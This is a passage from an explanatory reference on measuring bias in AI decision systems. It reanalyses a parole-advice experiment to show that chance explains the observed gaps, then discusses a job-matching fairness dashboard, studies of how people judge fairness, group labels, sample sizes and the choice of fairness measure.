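The researchers adapted their measures from *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), but ignored the direction of each gap so that participants who favour opposite groups wouldn't cancel out in the average. This also stops random differences from cancelling out. An unbiased person will usually be right slightly more often about one group than the other by chance, and the measure counts this as bias.

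The following calculation is this reference's own, not the researchers'. Imagine an unbiased participant who has a 60% chance of being right about every candidate, independently of the others. In the first condition, this person judges four Black and four white candidates. The number of correct decisions in each group follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances for the gap:

| Accuracy gap | 0 points | 25 points | 50 points | 75 points | 100 points |
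|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28.0% | 44.2% | 21.3% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

The expected gap is the average of these gaps, weighted by their probabilities:

0.442 × 25 + 0.213 × 50 + 0.058 × 75 + 0.007 × 100 ≈ 26.7 points

The same method gives an expected gap of 19.2 points with 8 candidates per group and 13.7 points with 16. The expected gap is approximately 0.80 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n), where n is the number of candidates per group, so quadrupling n roughly halves it.

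The table compares these figures with the results. It also includes the gap between groups in missed reoffenders, the share of reoffenders to whom participants granted parole. Only half of the candidates in each group had reoffended, so those gaps are calculated from 2, 4 and 8 people per group. The expected values assume that participants missed 40% of reoffenders.

| Average gap, in points | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
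|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, expected by chance | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Accuracy, observed by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, observed by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Missed reoffenders, expected by chance | 36.5 | 26.7 | 19.2 |
| Missed reoffenders, observed by race | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Missed reoffenders, observed by sex | 36.6 | 27.1 | 18.2 |

Chance alone would produce almost the whole pattern. It also explains the two puzzles, because the extra decisions would shrink the gaps by sex as well as by race, with or without a chart.

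The observed accuracy gaps are slightly smaller than the calculation predicts, probably because the calculation overstates the randomness. Some candidates are easier to judge than others, and every group had the same mix of people who reoffended and people who did not. For example, if participants were right about 80% of those who did not reoffend and 40% of those who did, the expected gaps would be about 24, 17 and 12 points.

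Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined common summaries of how much a classifier's performance varies between groups, such as the difference between the best and worst group, and found that random error inflates all of them. They use squared differences instead, because the average contribution of random error is then known and can be subtracted.

The same kind of correction eliminates the racial accuracy gap measured when participants decided alone. The average squared gap is the squared mean plus the variance, or 0.266² + 0.221² ≈ 0.12. Random error alone would produce an average squared gap of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.12.

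The experiment gives little reason to believe that the chart made decisions fairer. But it does not rule out that the participants were biased or that the chart had an effect, because the measure is very insensitive. With four candidates per group, a true bias of 10 points would raise the expected gap by only about one point.

### The researchers' own check

Daish and colleagues knew that the different numbers of decisions might matter. They report that, before recruiting anyone, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats an experiment many times with artificial data, and found the variability introduced by the design to be "non-significant".

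The researchers give no further details, so it is hard to tell why their result differs from the calculation above. They may have simulated signed gaps, which average zero for unbiased people however many decisions they make. The researchers switched to absolute gaps after pilot studies but do not say whether the simulation used them. With absolute gaps, the accuracy gap for 48 unbiased participants would be expected to fall by 13 points between the first condition and the last. That fall is more than three times its standard error, so most repetitions of the experiment would produce a significant but spurious improvement.

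The existing data may allow better comparisons. The researchers could draw 8 balanced decisions at random from each participant's 16 and 32, so that the gaps they compare are based on equal numbers of decisions. They could also compare the 16 decisions each participant made with a high-bias chart with the 16 made with a low-bias one. If people were reacting to the bias in the chart, the two sets should differ.

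After a short video about the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. In two cases out of five, then, they did not correctly identify which group, if any, the system treated unfairly, though the researchers call this a high degree of understanding. The chart also lowered the average usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Participants agreed with the AI's advice about as often with the chart as without it (56.6% and 58.9%, p = 0.31).

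### A dashboard for job matching

In the second experiment, by Verheyden and colleagues, participants looked for bias in a whole system instead of making decisions about individuals. The researchers worked with human-resources (HR) experts to build FairAware, a dashboard that described a program for suggesting vacancies to candidates. They gave the dashboard to 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers.

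The researchers invented 10,000 candidates, which let them plant biases and know the right answers. They gave women and people aged 54 or over two fewer skills on average. The program suggested a vacancy when a candidate's skills matched it closely enough, so these groups got fewer suggestions.

For each group, the dashboard gave four measures:

| Name in the dashboard | What it measures |
|---|---|
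| Group balance | The group's rate of suggestions compared with the average rate |
| Impact ratio | The group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group |
| Consistency | How often the most similar candidates got the same result |
| What-if fairness | How often the result would flip if only the group changed |

It also combined them into an overall score, using weights that users could change, and displayed the three groups with the worst scores. Users could also look at other groups, including combinations such as women aged 18 to 33.

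An accurate explanation of why the job-matching program didn't suggest a vacancy to a particular woman would list the skills she lacked. Changing only the gender on her record wouldn't change the result, because the program matched people on skills. The disadvantage becomes visible only when someone compares how often women and men get suggestions.

Participants chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". The other 14 answered incorrectly, but only four of them named the wrong group, and most of the rest were too vague.

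Participants did much worse on a test of whether they understood the measures. The median score was 39.6% before they used the dashboard for the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Before the tasks, 40 people chose the right meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list, but 16 of them scored zero when asked to explain the measure in their own words.

Test scores did not predict who found the disadvantaged group. Participants who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to succeed (p = 0.011), and HR employees did no better than job seekers. Verheyden and colleagues think this is because the dashboard makes the worst-scoring group obvious. That is an advantage over attributions, which require a reader to notice a pattern across cases. But choosing between measures or judging whether a gap is acceptable probably takes more understanding.

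People were also poor judges of how well they understood the dashboard. Their self-rated understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness measures (0.51), so the employee most confident about checking for bias may not be the most competent.

The 42 correct answers may overstate how much people learned from the dashboard. The researchers based the planted biases on ones that HR employees had described, so a participant could have guessed that women or older people were at a disadvantage without using the dashboard. Nobody did the task without the dashboard, or with explanations of single decisions in its place. An experiment with a less familiar bias, such as one against men or younger people, would be a stronger test.

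### Whether people think a visible gap is unfair

Seeing a disparity does not settle whether it is unfair. In one of the investment experiments by Gaba and colleagues, the fair model returned 50% to everyone. When the biased model returned 35% to one gender and 85% to the other, 58.0% of people chose the fair model. When it returned 55% and 65%, only 25.7% did. The size of the gap clearly mattered, but so did the returns to the less favoured gender, which in the second case were higher than under the fair model.

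*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, published in March 2026 by Tong, Jung and colleagues, tested whether information about the cause of a gap changes people's judgement. It asked 85 people about a program that detects cancer in patients of two races, called A and B. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate, and there were three times as many training data for race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

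| Final system | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Different, as in the separate models | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, people preferred systems that worked equally well for both races. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating, and people rated it significantly fairer than one that gave both races the average accuracy. There is weaker evidence that they preferred it to a system that gave both races the higher accuracy. Such a preference would be surprising, because giving both races the higher accuracy is better for race B and no worse for race A.

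Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a baseline for judging the final system. People also seemed more inclined to accept the accuracy gap when the race with the higher accuracy had less training data, perhaps because they thought cancer was harder to detect in the other group. When that race had more data, the three systems received similar ratings, which suggests that people were less sure the gap was legitimate.

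These results may not apply to the general public. The researchers recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, student dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 85 participants, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. The researchers excluded everyone who did not finish or gave inconsistent answers from the 380 people who started the survey. The statistical tests also treated ratings as independent, although each person answered all 28 questions.

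Still, the study identifies a risk in showing a disparity together with an account of its cause. A provider could truthfully report that its program is less accurate for one group and add that separately trained models had the same gap. People might then accept the gap as natural, even if collecting better data would have reduced it.

### What group figures can add

Group figures let people compare a classifier's decisions across groups, which explanations of single decisions do not. They can reveal bias through a proxy that nobody has identified, and bias in a classifier that makes more mistakes about one group without using group membership. They also show how large the problem is. Anyone with records of the decisions can calculate them, without access to the classifier and without needing to know whether an explanation is faithful.

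Group disparity figures do not show what caused the gap or which decisions are wrong, so the loan reviewers who learned of a bias against women still could not tell which women would repay. Explanations may help here, for example by showing that the classifier relies on something irrelevant. The chart in the parole study combined the two by showing how much each feature contributed to the overall gap, but it is not yet known whether this works with a real classifier.

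### Group labels

Measuring a group disparity requires knowing who belongs to which group, and organisations often don't collect this information. Guessing it from names or addresses can make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an auditor of the bank guesses each applicant's group correctly 90% of the time, in both groups. The auditor would label 180 applicants as group B, but only 90 of them would belong to it. If the mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the approval rate for these 180 would be 50% instead of group B's true 35%, and the measured gap between the groups would be about 15 points instead of 30.

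An auditor could count each person partly in each group, according to the probability of membership, instead of making a firm guess. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that the resulting estimate is still biased if those probabilities are inaccurate. It derives the size of the error for measures that include false positive and false negative rates, so an auditor can at least give a plausible range.

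Error rates need a second kind of label, the right decision in each case, which a bank usually lacks for the applicants it refused.

### Enough cases

The parole study shows that figures from a few cases can be very misleading, and the same problem affects audits of classifiers. In the bank's table, group B's 40% rate of wrongful refusal is based on 50 good borrowers and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to establish that the rate is higher than group A's 5%. But if only five of those borrowers were women over 60, a 40% rate among them would mean two wrongful refusals, with a standard error of about 22 points.

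Comparing many small groups makes large measured gaps almost inevitable. Lum and colleagues simulated a classifier that was 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, with 50 people in each. The measured accuracy of the best and worst groups would typically differ by more than 25 percentage points by chance. They also trained a real classifier on US census data, where the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. The usual method indicated clear differences by race and age in how often the classifier correctly identified people with high incomes, but after correction for chance variation, the data were compatible with no difference.

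The FairAware dashboard hid results for small groups and displayed a note that there were not enough data. This prevents false alarms, but it is not a satisfactory solution. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups could further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Gathering more cases from these groups would be better, where possible.

### A choice of measure

A disparity can be large on one measure and absent on another. The parole study's chart used the share of denials that were correct. If 70% of denials were correct for both races, the chart's red line would be at zero, even if the system denied parole to 20% of white candidates and 50% of Black candidates. The job-matching program would do well on what-if fairness because it used only skills, but it would do badly on group balance.

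People affected by a decision may choose different fairness measures than experts would. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess the fairness of a credit-rating program. The participants considered many features besides legally protected ones, matched different measures to different features, and generally tolerated only smaller gaps than experts do. Some wanted to design their own measure.

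Someone who has chosen a measure must still decide how large a gap is acceptable. According to the same paper, experts commonly use either the 80% rule, which is based on the ratio of the groups' rates, or a maximum difference of 10 percentage points. These rules can give different results. If a lender approves 8% of one group and 4% of another, the 4-point difference is within the 10-point limit, but the second group's rate is half the first's, which fails the 80% rule.
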